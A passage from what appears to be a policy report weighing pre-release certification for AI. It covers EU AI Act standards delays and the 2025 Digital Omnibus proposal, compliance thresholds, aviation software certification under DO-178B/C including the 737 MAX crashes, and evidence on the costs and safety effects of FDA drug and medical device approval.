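A rule can cause long delays even if each review is quick. Suppose approved assessors can complete 40 reviews a year and companies submit 60. After one year, 20 applications are waiting and a new applicant must wait six months for a review to start. After two years, the wait is a year.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, required notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices, to qualify again under stricter rules. It also required manufacturers to get new certificates for devices already on sale. Too few notified bodies qualified in time to handle the work. In March 2023 the EU extended a May 2024 deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest of these devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

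The AI Act then had too few assessors and too few standards. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, it has to interpret the requirement itself and risk the authorities disagreeing. A missing standard can also lengthen the queue for assessors, because some manufacturers need a notified body only when they have no standard to follow.

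The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), which it updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management systems, and were still working on the rest. Member states were also late approving assessors.

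In November 2025 the European Commission responded by proposing to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. The duties on stand-alone systems would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and those on AI in regulated products would start after 12 months. The proposal also set the latest possible start dates, which the final law adopted as fixed dates.

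The Commission put the savings from its AI proposal at €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives a maximum of €429.5 million a year and breaks it down:

| Proposed change | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| Postponing the high-risk rules | €68 million to €204 million |
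| Extending small-business relief to somewhat larger companies | €2.5 million |

More than half of the maximum saving is unrelated to certification. Postponement also saves companies money only until the duties begin, unless standards have made compliance cheaper by then. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, and some stakeholders disputed this.

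Consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay, while the telecoms industry wanted a full year after the standards were ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the EU "only bought (itself) more time". With one standard published 14 months before the first new deadline, the EU could easily face the same problem again.

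### Whether thresholds solve the problem

Supporters of regulation reply that legislators can set thresholds to spare small firms and phase in duties as assessors become available. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as India's data protection law allows. The GDPR studies support this approach, since they describe a law that imposed much the same duties on all companies.

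Revenue thresholds work well for limiting the burden of fixed costs at frontier developers. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue might spend $2 million on compliance, or 0.4 percent, which is too little to give it much reason to stay below the threshold. Thresholds don't reduce the cost of delay for the large companies that remain covered. Phasing in requirements helps with shortages only if legislators wait until assessors and standards exist, and the EU set its original dates before they did.

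Thresholds fit open-weight developers less well. These developers publish models for anyone to download and run, so they may earn little from them directly. Under the American state laws, a developer with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the main duties even if its model is as capable as a covered rival's. A threshold based only on computing would cover that model, but it could also impose a fixed cost on a nonprofit or university with little income. Delay would lose open-weight developers fewer sales, though they could still lose users who build their products on another model. Checking before release matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

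Companies that modify other developers' models are mostly exempt from the rules on general-purpose models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a third is more than three times the EU's upper threshold, so very few small firms will reach it. But removing a model's safeguards can take far less computing. If legislators lowered the limit to cover such changes and required approval before release, a small firm could wait months to release an update it had written in a week.

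The EU exemption also ends when a firm turns a modified model into a high-risk product. A ten-person company that adapts a large model to rank job applicants will have to put its system through a conformity assessment. Its paperwork will be simpler than a large company's, but neither its size nor the thresholds for frontier models will exempt it. If the large model's developer later withdraws it, the company may have to adapt a new one and repeat much of the assessment.

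## What certification has cost and achieved in aviation

Regulators have certified aircraft software since the 1980s, so aviation has a long safety record to study, while the evidence on AI is mostly forecasts. Estimates of how much certification adds to software costs range from 25 percent to several hundred percent. As of 2014, nobody had blamed software for a crash in passenger service, though nobody had shown that certification was the reason. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners then crashed, the first in 2018, killing 346 people in total. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and its flight control software contributed to both crashes.

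### How severity sets the workload

The FAA certifies complete aircraft and engines, not software by itself. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, explains that many dangers come from unexpected interactions between systems that engineers had thought were separate. He describes a process that starts with the whole aircraft. The manufacturer works out what each system could do wrong and how much harm would follow. Software is then rated on a scale from level A, if it could bring the aircraft down, to level E, if it could do no harm.

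The level determines how many objectives developers must meet under DO-178B, a set of guidelines from 1992, or its 2012 revision, DO-178C. A manufacturer may propose another method if it can show that the method serves the same purpose. The newer counts in the table come from a later talk by Rushby, *Explaining Software Certification*.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
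|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The aircraft can't keep flying and land safely | 1 in 1 billion | 66 | 71 |
| B | Much smaller safety margins, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 1 in 10 million | 65 | 69 |
| C | Noticeably smaller safety margins, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | 62 |
| D | A slight nuisance, such as a routine change of flight plan | 1 in 1,000 | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | None | 0 | 0 |

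Suppose a fuel system must warn the crew when a tank holds less than 500 kilograms. The developers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record which code serves which requirement. They base their tests on the requirements, then measure which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be a leftover that could do something unexpected in flight. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do more of the checking.

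### A target that nobody can test

The target for level A comes from simple arithmetic, which Rushby sets out. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. Each aircraft has 10 important systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in 10 ways, which makes 100 possible catastrophes. To keep the expected total to about one over the life of the fleet, each kind of failure can have a rate of at most

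1 ÷ (10⁷ hours × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

or one in a billion flight hours. The accident record of older aircraft, which had much less software, leads to the same figure. They had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Dividing that tenth among 100 possible failures again gives one in a billion hours. Manufacturers now build some types in the thousands and fly them more, so the same rate would allow more accidents per type, but regulators have kept the figure as an aid to judgement.

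No one can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. DO-178B doesn't require such testing. Its objectives all concern whether the software correctly does what its requirements specify, and software for more dangerous jobs has to meet more objectives. Rushby calls this a conundrum because it isn't obvious how more evidence of correctness makes a failure rate of one in a billion hours more believable than one in 10 million.

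His answer is that the extra work makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous flaw at all. The probability of a failure on a given flight is then the product of two numbers:

P(failure) = P(the software has a dangerous flaw) × P(the flaw causes a failure on that flight).

If level A work leaves a 1 percent chance of a dangerous flaw, there is a 99 percent chance that the software will never cause a catastrophe, however long the fleet flies. To guard against the other 1 percent, manufacturers and regulators rely on flight tests and on the slow growth of a new fleet. Ten aircraft might make 10,000 flights in their first six months, and if nothing goes wrong, that experience justifies flying more of them.

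Rushby suggests that tests need only show that any flaw would cause a failure on fewer than one flight in 1,000, but this standard is too weak. At that rate, the chance of completing 10,000 flights without a failure is only about 0.005 percent. For a 90 percent chance, the rate would have to be about one in 100,000. The general argument still holds, because a small early fleet limits how many people a hidden flaw can hurt.

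### Why the cost estimates disagree

Hilderman, who works for AFuzion, a consultancy that helps companies comply with DO-178C, estimates in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* that following the standard adds 25 to 40 percent to the cost of developing software. His breakdown by level implies a higher figure for much of this software. He estimates that level D costs 15 percent more than good consumer or financial software, and that level C takes 35 percent more effort than level D. Combined, these estimates make level C 55 percent more expensive than the consumer or financial software (1.15 × 1.35 = 1.55). He expects only small further increases for the levels above C.

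Figures for programmers' output suggest much larger differences. *What is the Development Effort?*, a comparison by the engineering firm Solcept, quotes 3 to 12 lines of code a day at level A, 8 to 20 at B, 15 to 40 at C and 25 to 64 at D. A programmer therefore produces five to eight times as much at level D as at level A, whereas Hilderman's percentages imply a ratio of about 1.5.

Part of the gap arises because the output figures compare different programs. Level A software might control the aircraft's flight, while a failure in level D software is a nuisance. The more dangerous program is often harder to write, with or without a standard. From level B to level A, DO-178B adds only one objective and requires more independent checking, but output falls by roughly half. The added objective alone probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

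Estimates of the cost of certification also depend on the baseline. Hilderman compares certified software with the work of companies that already plan, review and test in an orderly way. Solcept compares it with ordinary product development with little documentation. On Solcept's scale, a well-organised project costs three times as much as an ordinary one, a level C or D project five times as much, and a level A or B project seven times as much. A level A project therefore costs only 2.3 times as much as a well-organised one.

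*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification (testing and other checks) as on all other development. This includes testing that a company would do anyway. If a project would normally spend equal amounts on verification and other development, increasing verification to seven times the cost of other development would quadruple the project's total cost.

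Estimates differ even when their baselines are similar. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that level C can add more than 150 percent to costs, relative to much the same kind of company as Hilderman uses for comparison. His figure is 55 percent, nearly three times lower. Experience may account for some of the difference, since Hilderman says that a company's first certified project is never cheap. Commercial interests may also contribute. A compliance consultancy benefits if certification looks affordable, while Moy's employer, AdaCore, benefits if the usual methods look expensive, because it sells tools meant to make verification cheaper.

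*ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program-checking tool, estimates that certifying a complex level A system costs more than $25 million and takes at least five years. It also gives a cost of about $100 per line of code, based on a rate of 3 to 12 lines a day. That figure fits only the fastest rate, assuming an engineer costs $1,200 a day. At three lines a day, the same engineer would cost $400 per line. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that the radio and cockpit maker Rockwell Collins at one point spent more on certifying its products than on developing them, partly because of the difficulty of getting approval in several countries.

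Even the lowest of these figures is far above The Future Society's estimates of compliance costs for large AI models, which range from 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment. The main reason is that the AI estimates cover tests of a finished model and checks on a company's procedures, while aviation developers have to justify each part of the product. A law that required the same of AI developers would cost them much more than an audit, and they might not be able to comply.

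Some of aviation's certification spending may also do little for safety. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) estimates that the detailed tests DO-178C requires take about two days for each function, or small unit of code, and says that engineers generally consider them of fairly low value. At that rate, a program with 2,000 functions would need 4,000 working days of testing, or about 18 years of one person's time.

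Mathematical proof can replace some of this testing. Airbus began moving proof tools from research into its software teams in 2001, but under DO-178B it had to persuade the authorities to accept them as an alternative method. DO-178C recognised such proofs about a decade later. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus spent less effort on proofs than on the tests they replaced. The business-jet maker Dassault spent about a month on preparation, then saved about a month of one person's work on each new release. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites industry surveys that put typical savings at 30 to 50 percent, though Airbus has published no financial figures.

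### Safety equipment that small aircraft may go without

High certification costs can make flying more dangerous if they keep useful equipment out of cockpits. Airliners show how much such equipment can improve safety. Disoriented pilots used to fly sound aircraft into the ground or a mountain, and these accidents caused about half of all aviation deaths. Rushby credits warning systems that depend on software with largely eliminating these accidents.

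Dmitriev and colleagues argue that affordable equipment could prevent some accidents of this kind in small aircraft, along with some in which the pilot loses control. They call the cost of complying with DO-178C a major hindrance. The market is small, so makers have few buyers to spread that cost across. If certification costs $1 million and the maker sells 1,000 units, it has to charge each buyer $1,000 to recover the cost. That is trivial for the owner of an airliner, but it may deter the owner of an old two-seater from buying the equipment.

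The FAA has accepted part of this argument. In 2014 it made approval easier for angle-of-attack indicators, which show a pilot how close the wing is to stalling. A maker could certify that its indicator met an industry standard, provided the aircraft didn't need the indicator for safe flight. In 2017 the FAA rewrote Part 23, its design rules for small aeroplanes. It replaced many detailed requirements with broader safety goals, which manufacturers can meet by following industry standards the agency has accepted.

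Accident totals would be a poor way to tell whether the easier rules for indicators saved lives. If 10 percent of owners installed one and it prevented a fifth of their stall accidents, total stall accidents would fall by 2 percent. With 100 such accidents in a normal year, that would be two fewer, while chance alone often changes the total by ten. Comparing owners who install an indicator with those who don't could overstate its benefit, because people who buy optional safety devices may also be more careful pilots. Dmitriev and colleagues present the safety benefit as a possibility and don't measure it.

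There is still a reasonable case for easier approval of indicators that the pilot can ignore, because a faulty one does limited harm, but the case is much weaker for equipment that takes control of the aircraft.

### A good record without a proven cause

Rushby (2011) reported that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software, at least among airlines that met North American and Western European standards. Software engineer Dewi Daniels found the same in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. He called the result "comforting and surprising" but warned that nobody had published data showing that the DO-178B software standard was responsible.

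There is no group of uncertified airliners to compare with the certified ones. Companies don't publish their internal defect records, so researchers learn about defects mainly from accident and incident reports. Daniels cites one study that ran automated checks on the software of a military transport aircraft and found no significant difference in the rate of suspect code between levels A and B. He proposes an experiment in which teams would take the same existing program through levels D, C, B and A, and count the defects they found and the hours they spent. The results would also settle much of the argument about cost.

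The Airbus A320 family had flown about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, but Rushby calculates that this record alone gives only about an even chance of another 100 million hours without one. He also points to several dangerous incidents. In one, in 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the fuel computers had failed to keep them supplied. The system had given control to a computer that could no longer send commands, and had kept the backups switched off. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

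The pattern of incidents is better evidence that DO-178B works than the lack of crashes is. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178B concentrates on making the code match its requirements, which rarely goes wrong, and gives much less protection against errors in the requirements themselves. This pattern is what one would expect if the standard worked, though experienced programmers and heavy testing might have produced it without the standard.

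Pilots may also deserve some of the credit for aviation's safety. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 and disrupted its flight, the pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that crews are becoming less able to recover from such failures. He warns against dropping certification objectives to save money while nobody knows which of them matter.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them.

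On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, on Lion Air flight 610. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the same aircraft the day before, an off-duty pilot had recognised a similar problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know they had been used. Less than five months later, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

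Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the fault, so it rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below catastrophic. This wrong assumption made the system look less dangerous, and aircraft rules are strictest about failures classed as catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, examined the problem in 2019. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* recommends that manufacturers allow for the effect of several alarms at once. Aerospace America reported that Boeing had not tested pilots with all the relevant alerts before certification.

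In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the aircraft's two crashes on Boeing's design and management and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The staff found that MCAS did not meet Boeing's own design requirements. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The staff concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were inadequate.

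Much of the dispute concerns delegation, in which the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees decide whether the product complies. European authorities charge manufacturers a fee for their oversight, while the FAA relies heavily on these employees. Rushby, writing before the crashes, acknowledged that delegation looks like a fox guarding a henhouse. He also gave two arguments for it, that insiders may know a system better than any outsider and that using them puts far more people to work on oversight.

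The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General confirmed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it found that the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS and hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements didn't ensure enough independence for employees doing certification work on the FAA's behalf. FAA engineers struggled to balance their own certification work with overseeing Boeing.

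The FAA's own engineers might have missed the fault even if they had done all the work, since they too might have accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots. But delegation made it easier for the agency to approve a system that it didn't understand. The same conflict of interest can arise when a company pays an outside auditor, though the auditor isn't the company's employee.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and managers who put improper pressure on them face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating certain decisions about critical new features.

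The reform left some problems unsolved. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that in February 2021 the inspector general wanted the FAA to go further. The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations and lists two as still open. One of those two is for the FAA to update its rule on changed products so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs. AI regulators would face the same problem each time a model was modified.

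### Conditions that AI doesn't share

Aviation's rule-makers have had time to learn because, as Rushby notes, new generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart. The standard was issued in 1992 and not updated until 2012. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, so a standard that took even two years to write could describe methods they had already abandoned.

Passenger aircraft also resemble one another, so a lesson from one type often applies to the rest. One set of rules suits them better than it would suit medical devices, which vary much more. General-purpose AI models differ less in their design than in how people use them. The same model may write a school essay and run a company's computers, and an accident in one use may provide little information about the others.

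Each serious aviation accident leads to a full investigation, and the findings shape later rules and designs. The lessons can still come too late, as they did for the passengers in the second 737 MAX crash. AI has no comparable system, and no independent board routinely investigates incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

The greatest difference between flight software and a language model is that an engineer can trace a line of flight software to the requirement it serves, while no one can do this for each of the billions of numbers, set by the developer through training, that produce a model's behaviour. Most of the DO-178B objectives therefore have no obvious equivalent for the model itself, although a developer could apply them to the ordinary software around it, such as the controls that limit what an agent can reach.

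AI developers could copy the slow growth of a new aircraft fleet more easily, by starting with a few closely watched customers. But aviation's evidence comes from thousands of similar flights, with trained pilots ready to take over. A small group of customers may never try the uses that cause trouble later, and an AI agent may work for hours with nobody watching.

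## What approval has cost and achieved for medicines and medical devices

Governments have tightened or relaxed approval requirements for medicines and medical devices at known dates, sometimes for only some products, so the evidence is closer to an experiment than aviation's safety record is. Most studies suggest that approval requirements lead to fewer and more expensive new products. Their effect on safety seems to depend on how new the product is and what evidence the agency demands.

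### Two ways to be wrong

An agency that decides whether a product may go on sale can err by approving something harmful or useless, or by refusing or delaying something that would have helped. Demanding more evidence makes bad approvals rarer but delays good products longer, so an agency needs a better test to reduce both errors at once.

The harm from approving a bad drug is much easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. Suppose a heart drug that would prevent 1,000 deaths a year waits two extra years for approval. About 2,000 people die who might have lived, but their families blame heart disease, and nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. If the agency approves a drug that kills 200 people, the victims can be identified, doctors file reports and legislators hold hearings. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for too much evidence.

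The Mercatus Center's *Maze of FDA Regulations Slows Medical Innovation to a Crawl* extends this argument to devices that nobody develops because the time and expense of approval deter entrepreneurs. No one can list these devices, so the argument alone can't show how large the loss is. An agency's successes can be equally hard to see. People can recognise Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide as a success only because other countries sold the drug.

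### What a new medicine costs

The FDA traditionally expects at least two well-controlled trials before it approves a drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. The best-known estimate of the cost of reaching approval is an average of $2.6 billion per approved drug. It comes from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), which surveyed 10 companies about 106 drugs.

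Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*, used public company accounts to estimate the cost of developing a new drug. They found usable figures for 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. After a correction in 2022, their average is $1.6 billion per drug and their median is $1.1 billion. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, give a lower average of $0.9 billion.

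All three estimates include money spent on drugs that failed and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. The table breaks down the averages, in 2013 dollars for the survey and 2018 dollars for the other two.

| Estimate | Spending on the approved drug | Spending on failures | Cost of capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | $1,395 million, including failures | Included at left | $1,163 million | $2,558 million |
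| Wouters and colleagues | $374 million | $658 million | $527 million | $1,559 million |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | $173 million | $343 million | $364 million | $879 million |

Spending on the successful drug itself is about a quarter of the total in Wouters and colleagues' estimate and a fifth in Sertkaya and colleagues'. To allow for failures, Wouters and colleagues divide the spending in each phase by the chance that a drug in that phase will reach the market. Only 13.8 percent of drugs that enter phase 1, the first trials in people, win approval, so every $10 million spent on phase 1 of a successful drug counts as $72 million.

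Much of the gap between the two higher estimates comes from different estimates of what work before human trials costs. DiMasi and colleagues attribute 42.9 percent of the total cost to this work, relying partly on assumptions about how long it takes. Wouters and colleagues found a median share of 9.6 percent for the 19 drugs with direct figures, though company accounts often leave out early research. When they applied the 42.9 percent share to all their drugs, their average rose to $2.6 billion, close to DiMasi and colleagues' figure of $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars.

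Neither sample is typical of the industry. The 10 companies in the survey were large and volunteered confidential figures that nobody else could check. The public accounts mostly covered smaller firms, whose operations may be cheaper. A few very expensive drugs also raise the averages. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* examined 38 drugs approved in 2019 and put the average at $1.31 billion but the median at $708 million.

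### How much of that is the price of approval

None of these totals measures the cost of regulation, because companies would run some trials even if no law required them, to find out whether their drugs worked. The success rates that Wouters and colleagues used give a rough idea of how many drugs the FDA's decision itself stops. Of every 100 drugs that enter human trials, companies abandon about 83 before applying for approval. The FDA approves 83 percent of the applications it receives, so it turns down about three of the remaining 17 drugs and about 14 reach the market.

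Companies drop many drugs in development because trials show that they don't work or are too toxic. Some of these drugs would have gone on sale if nobody had required the trials, so part of the spending on failures protects patients from bad drugs. It would be wrong to count all of that spending as waste, as critics of the FDA sometimes do, or to count all of it as a benefit of the agency's rules.

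The cost of delay is easier to estimate. Wouters and colleagues assume a cost of capital of 10.5 percent a year. If a company had already spent $1,032 million, their average for a drug and the failed candidates along the way, another year's delay would add about $108 million in capital costs, before counting lost sales.

### When the United States changed its rules for drugs

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law that made companies prove a new drug works. He used data from the years before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. Companies had introduced an average of about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it, and he attributed the whole drop to the law. He used sales and prices to estimate patients' losses. After subtracting the money they saved by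 not buying useless drugs, he estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

The main criticism of Peltzman's study is that other things changed at the same time. Introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and thalidomide made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere. Britain, which had no comparable law, also saw a smaller decline. Peltzman's count gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. He also used sales to measure value, although doctors had been prescribing many drugs that didn't work. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products from before the law and eventually judged nearly a third of them ineffective. The law probably reduced the number of new drugs, but Peltzman's figures don't show how many good ones patients lost.

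In 1992 Congress made drug companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the agency promised to meet deadlines in return. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated how much patients and companies gained because the fees that drug companies pay the FDA brought drugs to market sooner. They put the gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. They also estimated that at most 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

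Even the study's lowest estimate of the gain is 2.5 times its highest estimate of the loss. But the study derived the gain from what people paid for drugs and didn't measure anyone's health, so a drug that sells well and does little would count as a benefit. It also left out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter (a co-author of *An FDA for AI?*), Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. The first group had about five times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and about four times the odds of a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates have very wide margins of error, and FDA officials disputed some of the data. Difficult applications may also take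 until the deadline to review, so the safety problems could come from the drugs themselves rather than from rushed reviews.

A later study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Nicholas Downing and colleagues, 2017), partly answers the objection about data. It followed 222 new drugs and found that those approved close to a deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety problems. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had about half the usual rate. This suggests that the danger comes from rushing to meet a deadline rather than from fast review in general, but it does not prove it, because reviewers can clear the simplest and safest applications fastest.

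If the rush is to blame, adding reviewers would help more than extending deadlines. An understaffed AI agency with 30 days to decide could make the same mistake.

### Harms that appear after approval

Of the 222 drugs in Downing and colleagues' study, 71 had a serious safety event after approval. Companies withdrew three of them, and most of the other events were new boxed warnings or public safety alerts. The median time from approval to an event was about four years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that a drug has a 20 percent chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal within 25 years.

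A warning may come late because the harm was too rare to show up in trials, not because the agency made a mistake. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. In a trial with 3,000 patients, the chance of having no cases is 74 percent (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Once a million people have taken the drug, about 100 will have had liver failure. To find the problem before approval, the company would need a trial many times larger, and patients who could benefit would wait while it ran.

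Figures on later safety problems also depend on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on limited evidence. The agency later took some safety action on 36 of them (69 percent), but most of these actions were ordinary additions to the warnings on the label. Downing and colleagues counted only boxed warnings, safety alerts and withdrawals, and found a rate of 32 percent in their study. At most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23 percent) had one of those events. Comparing the 69 and 32 percent figures therefore doesn't show that early approval is more dangerous. Downing and colleagues' own comparison suggests that it is, since drugs with accelerated approval had about twice the rate of events.

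### How much evidence to demand

The FDA usually wants no more than a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) argue that the limit should vary with the disease. They weighed the harm of approving a useless drug, including its side effects, against the harm of rejecting one that works, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, they calculated a best limit of about 24 to 28 percent. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, slightly stricter than the FDA's standard.

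The right limit also depends on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates work. Trials at the usual standard would detect nine of them and also pass about two of the 90 useless drugs. With a 25 percent limit, the agency might approve all 10 good drugs along with 22 useless ones. A patient with no other hope might accept those odds, but doctors would struggle to tell which drugs to prescribe. Companies might also respond to an easier standard by submitting weaker candidates, which would raise the share of useless drugs. Matching the standard to the stakes is still a good idea, even if people disagree about the exact percentages.

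### Medical devices and the similarity route

American law puts medical devices into three classes. Makers of class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, generally need only register their facilities. A maker of a class II device usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a procedure called 510(k) after a section of the law. Class III covers the riskiest and most novel devices, which need premarket approval based on clinical evidence. The quality of that evidence varies, and *From Registry to Reality* notes that the FDA requires randomised, blinded trials from only a minority of makers of class III devices.

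Approval seems to take a much larger share of development costs for devices than compliance would for AI models. In 2010 Josh Makower and colleagues surveyed American device companies. They put the average cost of bringing a device through 510(k) at $31 million, including $24 million for FDA-related activities. For premarket approval, the figures were $94 million and $75 million. On these estimates, regulation would account for nearly four-fifths of the cost on either route.

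These shares are almost certainly too high as estimates of compliance cost. The survey counted everything a company spent on stages linked to the FDA, including clinical studies and engineering that a careful company would do anyway. Industry groups supported the survey, and most of the companies approached didn't reply, so companies with complaints may be overrepresented. Rogers (2025), who cites the FDA-related figures in *Regulating the Innovators*, notes that the 204 firms in the sample were mostly at an early stage. Such firms have few products over which to spread the cost.

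### Europe and the United States

European rules long allowed devices onto the market with less clinical evidence. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) looked at 27 newly certified heart devices. The devices reached European patients three to seven years before American ones, and only seven also had FDA approval.

To measure the effect on safety, Thomas Hwang and colleagues (British Medical Journal, 2016) followed 309 devices certified in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Of those approved first in Europe, 27 percent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for differences between the devices, they found that the rate was 2.9 times as high for those approved first in Europe.

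However, companies choose where to launch and may take their most experimental devices to Europe first, so part of the difference may come from the devices rather than the rules. The study also can't show how many patients benefited from getting a device years earlier, and European secrecy makes that harder to judge. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes one notified body's reply that it works for the manufacturer and regards the clinical data as commercially sensitive.

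In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) used a model to weigh what patients gain from better information about new coronary stents against what they lose by waiting for access. These stents are small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. European doctors used a new stent cautiously at first and changed their habits as they learned how good it was. American doctors had trial results from the start, so their use was steadier. Grennan and Town concluded that American testing requirements for stents were close to the best balance and that Europe would gain from more testing.

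This is some of the best evidence in favour of approval, because it counts the harm from both approving bad products and delaying or blocking good ones. It relies on doctors' choices being a good guide to patients' benefit, and it covers one high-risk product whose effects doctors can observe fairly quickly. Better monitoring after release would reduce the testing needed beforehand.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

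Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved into a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it did not move, before and after the change. The FDA made 12 of the moves from class III to class II on its own initiative. After these, patents and new devices rose by 140 to 337 percent, depending on the comparison group. The number of new firms submitting devices grew sevenfold, though from a base of only one firm every ten years for a typical device type. Companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions most, by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced.

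Serious injuries did not change consistently after these moves. Rogers' preferred comparison suggests a sizeable rise in hospitalisations, but the rise isn't statistically significant. With only 12 device types, the study could easily have missed real harm.

More surprisingly, after devices moved from class II to class I, hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61 to 71 percent compared with what Rogers would otherwise have expected. Deaths may have fallen too, but the estimate is weak because they were already so rare (one every five years for a typical device type). Prices of the related medical procedures fell by 32 percent, but by only about 13 percent when Rogers used human coders instead of a language model to match devices with procedures.

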